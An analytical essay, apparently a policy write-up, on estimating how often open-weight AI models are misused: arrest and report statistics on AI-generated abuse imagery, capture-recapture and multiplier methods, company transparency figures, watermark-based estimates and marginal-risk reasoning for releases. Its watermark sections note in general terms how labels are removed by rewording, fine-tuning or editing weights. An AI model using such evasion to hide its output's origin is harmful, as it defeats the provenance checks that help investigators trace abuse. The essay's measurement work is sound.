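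Most of the 273 suspects may never have used an image model. Police arrested the main suspect, a Danish man, in November 2024 for running a website that distributed AI-generated material. The others include alleged customers, and Australian police charged two alleged subscribers with possession. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* reports that police in Banja Luka, acting on information from Europol, arrested one person and carried out searches. In principle, one person with one downloaded model could have supplied all the material that led to these arrests.

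The number of suspects also depends on how police found them. Police had one website, and presumably its records, so they could identify many people at once. With two such websites, they might have identified twice as many suspects in 2025, even if the same number of people were making or viewing the material.

Europol said that the lack of national laws against AI-generated child abuse material made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. As countries pass these laws, arrests could rise even if behaviour stayed the same, because police will be able to act on conduct that was previously legal or hard to prosecute.

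### What police statistics measure

Researchers who study illegal drugs have dealt with this problem for decades. The amount of cocaine customs officers seize depends on how much smugglers send, but also on how many containers officers open, which ports they watch and what information they receive. One large shipment can account for much of a country's annual total. The European Union's drugs agency therefore warns that seizures reflect police resources and priorities as well as supply.

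Arrests for drug possession have the same weakness. In England and Wales, police recorded nearly twice as many cannabis possession offences in 2008–09 as in 2004–05. Over the same period, the share of adults who said in the national crime survey that they had used cannabis in the past year fell from nearly 10% to about 8%. In 2004, police had gained the power to issue cannabis warnings on the street, which made it much quicker to deal with someone carrying a small amount.

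A count of seized devices containing AI abuse material has at least three components:

devices found = offenders × share whom police search × share of those whose AI material examiners recognise

Suppose that in one year there are 10,000 offenders with one device each. Police search 1% of the devices, and examiners recognise AI material on 30% of those searched, so the count of devices with recognised AI material is 30. The next year there are 8,000 offenders, but police search 2% of the devices, and examiners with better software recognise AI material on 60% of those searched. The count more than triples to 96, even though there are fewer offenders.

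Police data from South Korea show that enforcement and public attention can quickly change the number of reported cases. In August 2024, the discovery of Telegram groups where people shared sexual deepfakes of acquaintances caused a national scandal, and police began a crackdown on 28 August. Reported cases averaged 12.66 a day in the first weeks of the crackdown, up from 1.85 a day earlier in the year (Asia Business Daily, *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*). The rate reached 17.57 a day in the week of 7 to 13 September and had fallen to 2.86 by late October (The Korea Times, 2024).

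The sevenfold rise in reports in the week the crackdown began probably came from victims who saw the news and checked whether they appeared in the groups, with some reporting images that people had made months earlier. Offending itself is unlikely to have risen that much. The 84% fall between September and October is harder to interpret. Arrests may have deterred people, but victims may also have already reported most of the older cases, or offenders may have moved to more private groups.

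A later crackdown on all kinds of online sex crime ran from November 2024 to October 2025. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports 1,553 deepfake offences, or 35.2% of the cybersex crimes that police detected. That percentage matches a total of 4,413 cases, which The Korea Herald gives as the number reported. Police uncovered 3,411 of those cases, and 1,553 would be 45.5% of that number. The crackdown's 3,557 suspects include people accused of other cybersex crimes, so that figure can't be used as a count of deepfake makers.

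Even a count limited to deepfake suspects would mix several kinds of people. The Asia Business Daily reports that in one 2024 case, police arrested two people who had run a Telegram channel selling deepfakes and booked 24 people who had paid to watch them. By late October 2024, police had caught 506 deepfake suspects. Of these, 411 were teenagers, and 78 were under the age of criminal responsibility, so a count of convictions would leave them out. Teenagers may make most of the images, but a pupil who makes deepfakes of classmates is probably also easier to identify than an adult who targets strangers, because the victims can guess who had their photographs.

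Two British figures are larger, but neither separates cases involving AI from the rest. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, a National Crime Agency (NCA) official says that police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month in relation to online child sexual abuse. Police Professional's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* reports about 123,000 recorded child sexual abuse offences in 2024, of which 29%, or roughly 36,000, involved indecent images. The NCA also says that officers are making more arrests than ever and that technology companies have been reporting more material, so the increase in arrests could partly reflect increased reporting.

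The most useful figure here would be a count of seized devices that contained an image model, prompts for abuse images and the resulting files, but no police force appears to have published one. The Korean figures are counts of offences and suspects, and Europol's count of 173 devices doesn't show what was on them.

### Whether the suspect made the image

A forensic examiner would struggle to produce such a series, because a file on a disk may not show where it came from. Many programs that run Stable Diffusion save the prompt and settings inside each picture, and this information can identify the model if it survives. Social media sites and messaging apps often remove it on upload, so a downloaded picture may not contain it. A watermark can sometimes identify the model instead.

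In *Traces of Abuse*, Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) list other evidence an examiner might find, such as deepfake software, innocent photographs of the victim that the suspect used as source material, and saved login details for the account that posted the result. They explain that such evidence can support the claim that a suspect made an image if it is more likely to be on the device of someone who made it than of someone who didn't.

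An invented example shows how this could distort a count. Suppose police seize 1,000 computers with AI-made abuse images, and 100 of the owners made images themselves while 900 only downloaded them. Of these owners, 95 makers and 90 downloaders have an image generator installed, perhaps because some downloaders use it for other things. If examiners assume that everyone with both the images and a generator is a maker, they will count 185 makers, nearly twice the true number. Counting only owners whose computers contain prompts matching the images would remove most of the errors, but it would also exclude makers who had deleted their prompts.

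Mai and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which investigators seize an image generator but find no prompts or pictures. A law passed in England and Wales in 2026 makes it an offence to possess a program made to create CSAM, but a general image model is not illegal just because it can produce such material. Investigators have to prove the program's purpose, perhaps from filenames or where it had circulated. When Mai and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet been prosecuted under such laws in England and Wales or the United States, so no court had decided how much evidence is enough.

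The capability may also come from a combination of harmless-looking files, such as a general image editor and an add-on that reproduces one person's face. An examiner who counted only files made for abuse would miss such a combination, but counting every model that could contribute to abuse would include many ordinary users.

### Dividing by the chance of being caught

If researchers knew what share of offenders police catch, they could estimate the total. This is the multiplier method:

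total offenders = offenders caught ÷ chance of being caught

If police caught 200 people in a year who had used a downloaded model to make abuse images, and the chance of being caught in a year was 2%, there would be 10,000 such people. The estimate depends heavily on the chance of being caught, since 1% would give 20,000 people and 4% would give 5,000.

Drug researchers often get the multiplier from a separate survey. If 1,000 heroin users in a city receive treatment in a year, and 20% of heroin users surveyed say they received treatment that year, the city has about 5,000 heroin users. The survey has to reach users who did not receive treatment as well as those who did.

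An equivalent survey for AI misuse would have to find people who make abuse images, including those police have never noticed, and ask whether they had been arrested. If researchers persuaded 150 users of an anonymous forum to answer honestly and three said yes, the arrest rate would be 2%. Even if the 150 were a random sample of offenders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 5.7%. With 200 people arrested, the total number of offenders could be from about 3,500 to 48,000.

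Offenders found through a forum would not be a random sample, because people on a forum are unusually likely to share what they make. Suppose that 1,000 offenders share their images and have a 10% chance of being caught, while another 9,000 keep theirs private and have a 0.5% chance. Police would catch 100 of the first group and 45 of the second, or 145 in total. Researchers who learned the 10% figure from a forum and applied it to everyone caught would estimate 1,450 offenders, when there were 10,000.

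Wyss and colleagues argue that AI makes offenders harder to trace, so the chance of being caught for older kinds of image abuse may not apply to AI-generated abuse. A man who secretly films his partner and later posts the video may be identifiable from a tattoo or the room in the background. If he generates a video from her public photographs, anyone with an internet connection could have made it. Blackmailers also no longer have to persuade victims to send intimate pictures, which used to take conversations on several platforms that might keep records.

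Wyss and colleagues work through four scenarios but do not measure how many offenders police catch, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also varies with the offence. They expect AI to make little difference to investigations of people who send unsolicited sexual images, since the most useful evidence comes from the sending. AI also made little difference in Anderegg's case, where a report from Instagram led police to him. But if AI lowers the chance of being caught, a multiplier based on older cases will give too low a total. If the older cases suggest a 4% chance and the true chance is 1%, the estimate would be a quarter of the true number.

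### Comparing two lists of offenders

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate the chance of being caught. Biologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch a batch of fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If 4% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 4% of all the fish.

With people, the two batches can be two sets of records. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> be the numbers of people on the lists, and *m* the number on both. If being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m* ÷ *n*<sub>2</sub>, should be about the same as the share of all offenders on the first, *n*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *N*. Solving for the total gives

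*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*

Suppose police files contain 400 people who made abuse images with AI, hotline files contain 300, and 12 people are in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 12 = 10,000. The files contain 688 different people, so more than 9,300 would be unknown to both organisations.

That result depends on 12 people. Even if every assumption held, chance variation in the overlap would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6,000 to 19,000. The assumptions could easily cause larger errors. If the true total is 10,000 and the lists stay the same length, the estimate changes with the recorded overlap as follows:

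| What happens | People recorded on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 12 | 10,000 |
| The hotline passes many of its cases to police | 60 | 2,000 |
| The lists mostly cover different groups | 3 | 40,000 |
| Analysts fail to match half of the people on both lists | 6 | 20,000 |

For AI-generated CSAM, the problem in the second row is the most obvious danger. Anderegg, for example, would be on both lists because Meta's report to NCMEC led to the police investigation. When hotline reports lead to police cases, people on the hotline's list are far more likely than others to be on the police list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Researchers could reduce this bias by removing police cases that began with a hotline report, but they would need to know how every case began.

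The third row could apply if police mostly learned about teenagers from their schools, while the hotline mostly received reports about adults who uploaded images to large websites. Few people would then be on both lists, even if each organisation found a good share of its own group. If nobody were on both lists, the formula would divide by zero.

Matching is difficult because a hotline may have only an account name or internet address, while police have a person's legal name. The formula also assumes that everyone on the lists is an offender. If 100 of the 300 people in the hotline files had done nothing wrong and none of them appeared in the police files, the correct estimate would be 400 × 200 ÷ 12, or about 6,700, rather than 10,000. The two lists also have to cover the same period, because the total changes as people start or stop offending.

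A more basic limitation is that the formula leaves out people who can't appear on either list. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 offenders ever share an image, and that police and the hotline each find people only among those 2,000. The expected overlap is then 400 × 300 ÷ 2,000 = 60, so the formula correctly gives the number who share images but leaves out the other 8,000. People who run a model at home and never send anyone the results can't appear on either list unless police search their computers for some other reason.

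With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the links between them. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, used this approach to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, compared with 2,744 in official and charity records. Other researchers later argued that the estimate was unreliable. Adding lists also doesn't help count people who have no chance of appearing on any of them.

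No published study appears to have applied the multiplier method or capture–recapture to the misuse of AI models. A police force and a hotline would probably have to make the first attempt together, since outsiders can't see the names needed for matching. Their lists would also have to record which model each person used and whether that person made the images. Without that information, the study would estimate how many people had been involved with AI-generated abuse images, including customers of websites like the one in Operation Cumberland who had never run a model.

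## Abuse records from monitored services, and watermarks

A developer that can't see how people use its downloadable model may still learn something from companies that log every prompt. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. They propose this mainly for identifying kinds of misuse, but one could also try to use the rate of abuse on hosted models as an estimate for downloaded ones. Another approach is to hide a signal, called a watermark, in everything a model produces and then look for it in material that people share.

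### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 that OpenAI filed in the same months of 2025. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users*. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, gives about the same number for April. The rate is therefore

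126,597 reports ÷ 900 million weekly users ≈ 1.4 per 10,000

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives a figure of more than 1 billion weekly users, which would lower the result only to about 1.3.

This is a rate of reports, and the share of users who tried to make abuse material could be different. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and its count includes follow-up reports. The number of people who used ChatGPT during the six months must also be larger than the number who used it in a typical week. If OpenAI filed an average of two reports per person and 1.5 billion people used ChatGPT during the half-year, it would have reported 0.4 people per 10,000. If its tools caught only one misuser in four, the true rate would be 1.7 per 10,000.

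The reports also cover more than attempts to generate images, because OpenAI reports uploads as well as requests (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*). Its totals don't separate the two, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a breakdown for its own reports. It filed 15,079 in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them (84%) came from hash matching, which finds copies of known images that users have uploaded (Anthropic, 2026). If the same share of OpenAI's reports came from hash matching, the rest would amount to only about 0.2 reports per 10,000 weekly users.

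Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months, or about 750 for every report it made to the hotline. It can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including using Claude from a country where it isn't offered, and it doesn't break down the total by reason. A count of misusers based on all these bans could therefore include many people who harmed nobody.

The number of bans has also changed too quickly to reflect users' behaviour alone. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the next half-yearly report, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. The latest total is almost eight times the 1.45 million figure. Misuse is unlikely to have grown that much in six months, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from new users, stricter enforcement or people opening new accounts after a ban.

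Some of the bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the number of appeals. If the same share of the bans that weren't appealed were mistakes, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Outsiders can't compute a rate for Anthropic because it doesn't publish its total number of users. It has disclosed only that its average monthly users in the European Union, over the six months to October 2025, numbered well below 45 million, a threshold in EU law. Anthropic also publishes detailed accounts of hacking, fraud and other abuse, but its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company chose them because they were notable and new.

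European law requires OpenAI to publish more, but dividing its reported enforcement actions by its reported number of users would give a figure with no clear meaning. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026, and warns against using the number for other purposes. The enforcement data cover the calendar year 2025 and several products, including the video generator Sora. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds that one item can lead to several recorded actions, and that OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions in the data.

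### From a hosted rate to an open-model rate

To apply the ChatGPT rate to an open-weight model, one has to multiply it by an unknown ratio, *r*:

open-model rate = hosted rate × *r*

If *r* is 1, people are as likely to misuse the open model as to misuse ChatGPT. There are good reasons to expect a higher value. Someone whom OpenAI has banned and reported has an obvious motive to switch to a model that nobody monitors and that can be modified so it never refuses. Tse and colleagues point out that people can run open-weight models without the labels that hosted services can attach to their output, which makes that output harder to trace. Mai and colleagues cite a study which found that people disproportionately use open-weight video models to create explicit content.

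Other factors lower *r*. Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, while anyone with a phone can type a request into ChatGPT. Many people who download open-weight models are researchers or work for companies. If 70% of a model's users belong to such groups and never misuse it, and the other 30% are as likely to misuse it as ChatGPT users are to misuse ChatGPT, *r* is 0.3.

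A high value is just as easy to reach. Suppose an open image model has 3 million direct users, and a share *m* of the people who misuse ChatGPT also misuse this model. If nobody else misuses it,

*r* = *m* × (900 million ÷ 3 million) = *m* × 300

ChatGPT has so many more users than the open model that even a small share of its misusers would greatly raise the open model's misuse rate if they used the open model. The table counts each of OpenAI's reports as one person.

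| *r* | Misusers per 10,000 open-model users | Misusers among 3 million users | Share of ChatGPT's misusers who also misuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 130 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 420 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1,300 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 4,200 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 42 | 12,700 | 10% |

Nobody knows whether one in a thousand or one in ten of ChatGPT's misusers also misuses an open image model. Both seem possible, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 100. Even 30 is not an upper limit. If the model had only 30,000 users, perhaps because it was a variant made for sexual images, 127 misusers would produce the rate in the last row.

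The value of *r* varies with the model and the kind of misuse. Many image generators run on a home computer with a good graphics card, but Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight language models need substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. For help with hacking, *r* may be close to 1 or below it, since people on cybercrime forums have mostly adopted mainstream AI products. For sexual images of children or of real adults, *r* is probably well above 1, because refusals and monitoring give people who want such images a strong reason to leave hosted services.

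The ratio also depends on whether one counts people or images. OpenAI says it immediately bans accounts involved in child abuse material, so a misuser caught early may make only a few requests. The same person running a model at home could make thousands of images. A model with an *r* of 3 for misusers might therefore have an *r* of 300 for misuses.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

Companies that host both open-weight and proprietary models could directly compare how often each kind is abused. Suppose such a company runs the same abuse detector on 100,000 accounts for each kind of model, and flags 14 accounts on the proprietary model and 42 on the open one. The estimate of *r* would be 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.5, which is far narrower than 0.3 to 30.

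The comparison would still leave out the people who matter most, those who moved to an open-weight model to avoid monitoring. They would run the model themselves, because a hosting company's customers know, or could find out, that it may log their prompts. These customers also don't need their own hardware, so one of the main reasons for a low *r* wouldn't apply to them. The result would be a good estimate for hosted copies of open-weight models but only a rough guide to downloaded ones.

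Police could help estimate *m*. When a report from OpenAI leads to a search, examiners could record whether the suspect's computer also contains an open-weight image model and prompts for abuse images. If they found both on 5 of 100 computers, *m* would be about 5%. For a model with 3 million users, that gives an *r* of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 34. The estimate would be too low if people whom OpenAI catches are less technically skilled than those it misses, as they may be. It would also omit anyone who used an open-weight model without trying ChatGPT.

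A survey would be a poor way to measure either rate at this level. At 1.4 misusers per 10,000 users, researchers would need honest answers from about 71,000 people to find ten misusers, and a small share of careless respondents could outnumber them.

Better data on the hosted rate may arrive sooner. The EU has designated ChatGPT as a service subject to stricter rules, and *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that OpenAI will have to help vetted researchers access data for studies of systemic risk. Researchers could ask how many separate accounts were behind the 126,597 reports, and how many accounts were active over the same six months. The answers would remove much of the uncertainty about ChatGPT but would not narrow the range for *r*.

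### Estimating a share from watermarked text

A watermark is evidence that content came from a particular model, wherever the content ends up. A common method for text uses a secret key to sort words into "green" and "red" and makes the model slightly favour the green words. A reader wouldn't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words. If a long passage has many more than chance would explain, it almost certainly came from the model.

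That precision has made watermarks unpopular with some users. When Anthropic added one to Claude's text in 2026, critics accused the company of surveillance. People who want to hide their use of AI can also have another model reword the text, which removes most of the signal. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) therefore introduces a watermark so weak that it reveals almost nothing about any single text but still shows roughly what share of a large collection came from the model.

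Their method colours each complete text green or red, based on its exact wording and a secret key. Half of all possible texts are green, so about half of any collection without watermarks will be green by chance. To answer a prompt, the system writes a candidate text and checks its colour. If the text is green, the user gets it. If it is red, the user gets it with probability e<sup>−ε</sup>, and otherwise the system discards it and writes another. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the watermark. When ε is 1, the system keeps 37% of red candidates, and about 73% of the finished texts are green.

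The share of watermarked texts in a collection is then

watermarked share = (green share − 0.50) ÷ (0.73 − 0.50)

This is the formula from randomized response, with the model's random choice of text replacing the coins. If 1,046 of 2,000 texts (52.3%) are green, about 10% of the collection is watermarked. A green text there has a 14% chance of being watermarked, so its colour would be very weak evidence against the person who posted it.

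Han and Hashimoto tested the method on mixtures of 2,000 short web-style texts in which between 10% and 90% had the watermark. At an ε of 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about four percentage points. The average bias was under half a point, and 90% of the estimates fell within about seven points either way. Raising ε to 3 narrowed that range to about three points but reduced privacy somewhat.

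A harder test used only 100 essays, all answering the same prompt. Even with an ε of 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, a typical error of about 11 percentage points. Results were worse for computer code than for essays, because there are fewer ways to write a correct program and so less freedom to choose green tokens.

These errors are acceptable for estimating how many student essays came from a chatbot, but too large for estimating rare events. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that small shares are the main difficulty. If 0.1% of a collection had the watermark, estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 18 million texts at an ε of 1. The method also fails on edited texts, since changing one word can change the colour of the whole text. If people edited half of the watermarked texts, the estimate would be about half the true share.

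The watermark would be most useful for a collection in which the model's output is common. If investigators estimated that 30% of 2,000 scam messages came from a particular model, that would help show which model scammers prefer, but not what share of the model's users are scammers.

### Watermarks in open-weight models

Han and Hashimoto's method only works if someone controls how the text is generated, and a developer gives up that control when it releases the weights. A program separate from the model handles the colours. It checks each candidate and keeps or discards it, so anyone who runs the model with ordinary software produces text without a watermark. The experiments used open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, but the researchers generated the text themselves with the watermarking program switched on.

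A company that hosts an open-weight model could use the method for its own customers, which would cover some indirect users but probably few of the worst ones. If a developer included the program with its download and asked people to leave it on, misusers would have the strongest reason to switch it off. If only one in ten misusers left it on, an estimate of the model's share of scam messages would be a tenth of the true figure.

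Developers can try to avoid this problem by training the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces it whatever software people use. Mai and colleagues, writing about image generators, report that studies disagree on whether further training removes such watermarks. Tse and colleagues state that people can remove or get around any built-in label by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. They consider these labels harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones, and say the same of fingerprints, which are signals for tracing a modified model back to the original.

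The test's sensitivity is the share of a model's images that still have a detectable watermark. Suppose researchers collect 10,000 abusive images and find a model's watermark in 2,000. If the watermark survives in 80% of that model's images, the model produced 2,500 of the 10,000, but if it survives in only 25%, the model produced 8,000. The survival rate probably differs between variants of the model. People who make abusive images often use fine-tuned variants, so a test on the original model could greatly overstate how many abusive images the watermark would reveal.

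Finding a watermark is therefore better evidence than failing to find one. A developer could search public sites for its watermark to establish a minimum number of abusive images made with its model, provided the detector rarely flags other images by mistake. Mai and colleagues point out that such a search finds only images that people distribute, although a watermark that survives in an image on a seized computer could help show whether the owner made or downloaded it.

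## How frequency and severity combine in a release decision

Whether a developer should release its next model depends on how much harm the release would add and how much good it would do, so even a perfect count of misusers is not enough to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A developer can multiply the two, leave out the harm that would have happened anyway, and weigh the result against the benefits.

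### The expected added harm of a release

For a single type of misuse,

expected added harm = users × rate × severity × added share

For each type of misuse, the rate is its prevalence, severity is the harm per misuse, and the added share is the part of the harm that would not have happened without the release. The total for a release is the sum over all types.

Suppose an open-weight model has one million users in its first year, and each person who misuses it does so once. One unit of harm is the harm done by one case of making abusive images.

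| | Abusive images | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rate | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected number of misusers | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Severity | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Added share | 30% | 10% |
| Expected added harm | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The catastrophe contributes more than three times as much expected harm as the abusive images. The release adds 0.01 expected catastrophes, so about 99 in 100 such releases would add none, and one would add a catastrophe that causes a million units of harm. A year after the release, the only visible harm would almost certainly be from the abusive images.

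Severity is partly a value judgement. Researchers can ask victims how abuse affected them, but someone still has to decide how many such cases are as bad as an epidemic. If the catastrophe were given a severity of 100,000 instead of a million, it would contribute only 1,000 units.

The added share refers to the amount of harm, though it is easily misread as a share of people. A man who would otherwise have used Photoshop to make two abusive pictures of a colleague might make twenty with the model. The release then accounts for eighteen of the twenty pictures, or 90%, without adding a misuser. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call the underlying quantity "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They want researchers to measure it by studying people using models, because most safety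 tests examine the model alone.

Benefits need to be measured in the same units as harms and discounted in the same way, since someone who would otherwise have used a similar model gains only the difference. Tse and colleagues list benefits such as safety research, use on private data that must stay on site, and versions for languages that large companies neglect. If the average user gains 0.005 units, the total benefit is 5,000 units, which is more than the harm from abusive images but well below the 13,000 units for both harms combined. Some benefits also reduce harm directly. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, points out that companies can use open-weight models to detect cyberattacks without sending confidential data to an outside firm.

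### What prevalence data can settle

Suppose researchers survey 3,000 randomly chosen users of the model, and 30 of them honestly say they have made abusive images. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.7% to 1.4%, which gives an expected added harm of roughly 2,000 to 4,300 units. This whole range is below the 5,000 units of benefit, so if abusive images were the only concern, the survey would be enough to make the decision. A larger survey would help less than a better estimate of the added share. If that share could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the harm could be anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000 units even if the rate were known to be exactly 1%.

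None of the 3,000 surveyed users has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophic misuse is therefore 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the assumed rate of one in ten million. At 0.1%, the expected added harm would be 100 million units, so based on the survey, the larger of the two terms could be anywhere between zero and 100 million.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. To bound the rate at one in ten million, researchers would need a sample of 30 million people, but the model has only one million users. Even a complete record of those users, with no catastrophe among them, would be consistent with a rate of three in a million and an expected harm of 300,000 units.

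Researchers could add the records of earlier models, but those help only if the new model is no more dangerous than the old ones. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986 contributed, they say, to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight.

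The usual alternative is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from its parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating likelihood and severity. In the invented example, ten of the million users might want to cause a catastrophe, and each would have a 1% chance of success with the model and a 0.9% chance without it. That gives the 0.1 expected catastrophes and the 10% share added by the model.

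An experiment would need about 150,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.9% to 1%, and it would be unethical to run. Researchers instead test whether a model helps with particular steps, such as solving laboratory problems, and ask experts how much those steps matter. The resulting estimates may be the best available, but they are based on very little data about actual misuse.

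### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. Their six steps for assessing it are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions made. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed had completed every step.

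Their approach can support restrictions as well as releases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, because open models made it much easier for people without technical skill to create sexual images of a specific person. They also thought it infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a laptop or phone, and favoured acting against variants made for abuse.

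A model that duplicates something already available adds little harm, so it makes sense to ask what a release adds. But a lack of evidence is not always good evidence that the added harm is small. Researchers can look for evidence of abusive images with reasonable effort. If the risk is instead a catastrophe with a chance of one in ten million per user, they would probably find nothing before it happened, whether or not the release was a mistake. A rule that allows release until someone has observed the harm would therefore allow every release that carries this kind of risk.

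Evidence about marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. NTIA stated in 2024 that no current model helped more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. In August 2025, OpenAI tested models on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology before releasing gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

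Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is incomplete as a guide to release decisions. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Small increases that add up

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. A new open-weight image generator may add a great deal of abuse compared with Photoshop, but very little compared with Stable Diffusion and its thousands of variants. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use.

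A post-AI baseline moves after every release. Suppose each of ten successive models raises total harm by 10% over the level before it, and regulators accept any increase of up to 10%. All ten models pass, but total harm ends up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk grow in this way undetected.

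Percentages can hide the size of an increase even for a single release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Using a post-AI baseline can also leave harm out of every company's estimate. If two companies are about to release equally capable image models, each can say its own release adds no harm because the other's model will be available anyway. If both release their models, they may together add 3,000 units of harm that neither has counted.

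The claim that another similar model adds no risk is often doubtful too. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), it holds only if misusers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Someone who has never heard of an obscure model with weak safeguards might well use a famous one.

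A fixed pre-AI baseline would reveal the accumulation, but on its own it is a poor guide to a single release decision, because withholding a tenth model will not remove the harm done with nine similar ones people already have. A developer could report both the post-AI comparison, to show what its own release would change, and the pre-AI comparison, to show how far the total had risen. A regulator could then limit the total and refuse a small increase once the limit was reached. Tse and colleagues make the milder recommendation that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

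Marginal risk is a bad excuse mainly when someone assumes, without checking, that a new danger merely duplicates an old one. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes too far when it calls the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. If ten laboratories each independently had that chance, an eleventh would raise the combined monthly risk from about 9.6% to 10.5%. Its marginal risk would be nearly the full 1%, so a correct calculation would not excuse it.

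### Starting from what the model can do

The precautionary view starts from a model's capabilities, because evidence of misuse may come too late to act on. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to release it once people have downloaded it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for cost-benefit analysis before any release of weights, but describes releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction as irresponsible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of access, with no release for a model that nobody can release safely.

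A model can also become more dangerous after its release. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that later improvements may give it abilities that early tests missed. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most capability a skilled team could get from the weights by modifying them. They also set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

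An open release can be partly reversed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, though determined ones can still find copies. Taking a model down could therefore substantially reduce a harm that depends on thousands of casual users, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe that requires only one determined person with a copy.

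There are two strong objections to the precautionary view. The first is that capability alone does not produce harm, since someone also has to want to cause it and be able to carry it out. NTIA notes that designing a biological weapon may be easier than producing it, which takes laboratory equipment and expertise. The second is that withholding a model also harms people if, for example, hospitals or security teams would have used it to protect them. These people are as hard to count as the victims of misuse, because nobody records the harm a withheld model would have prevented.

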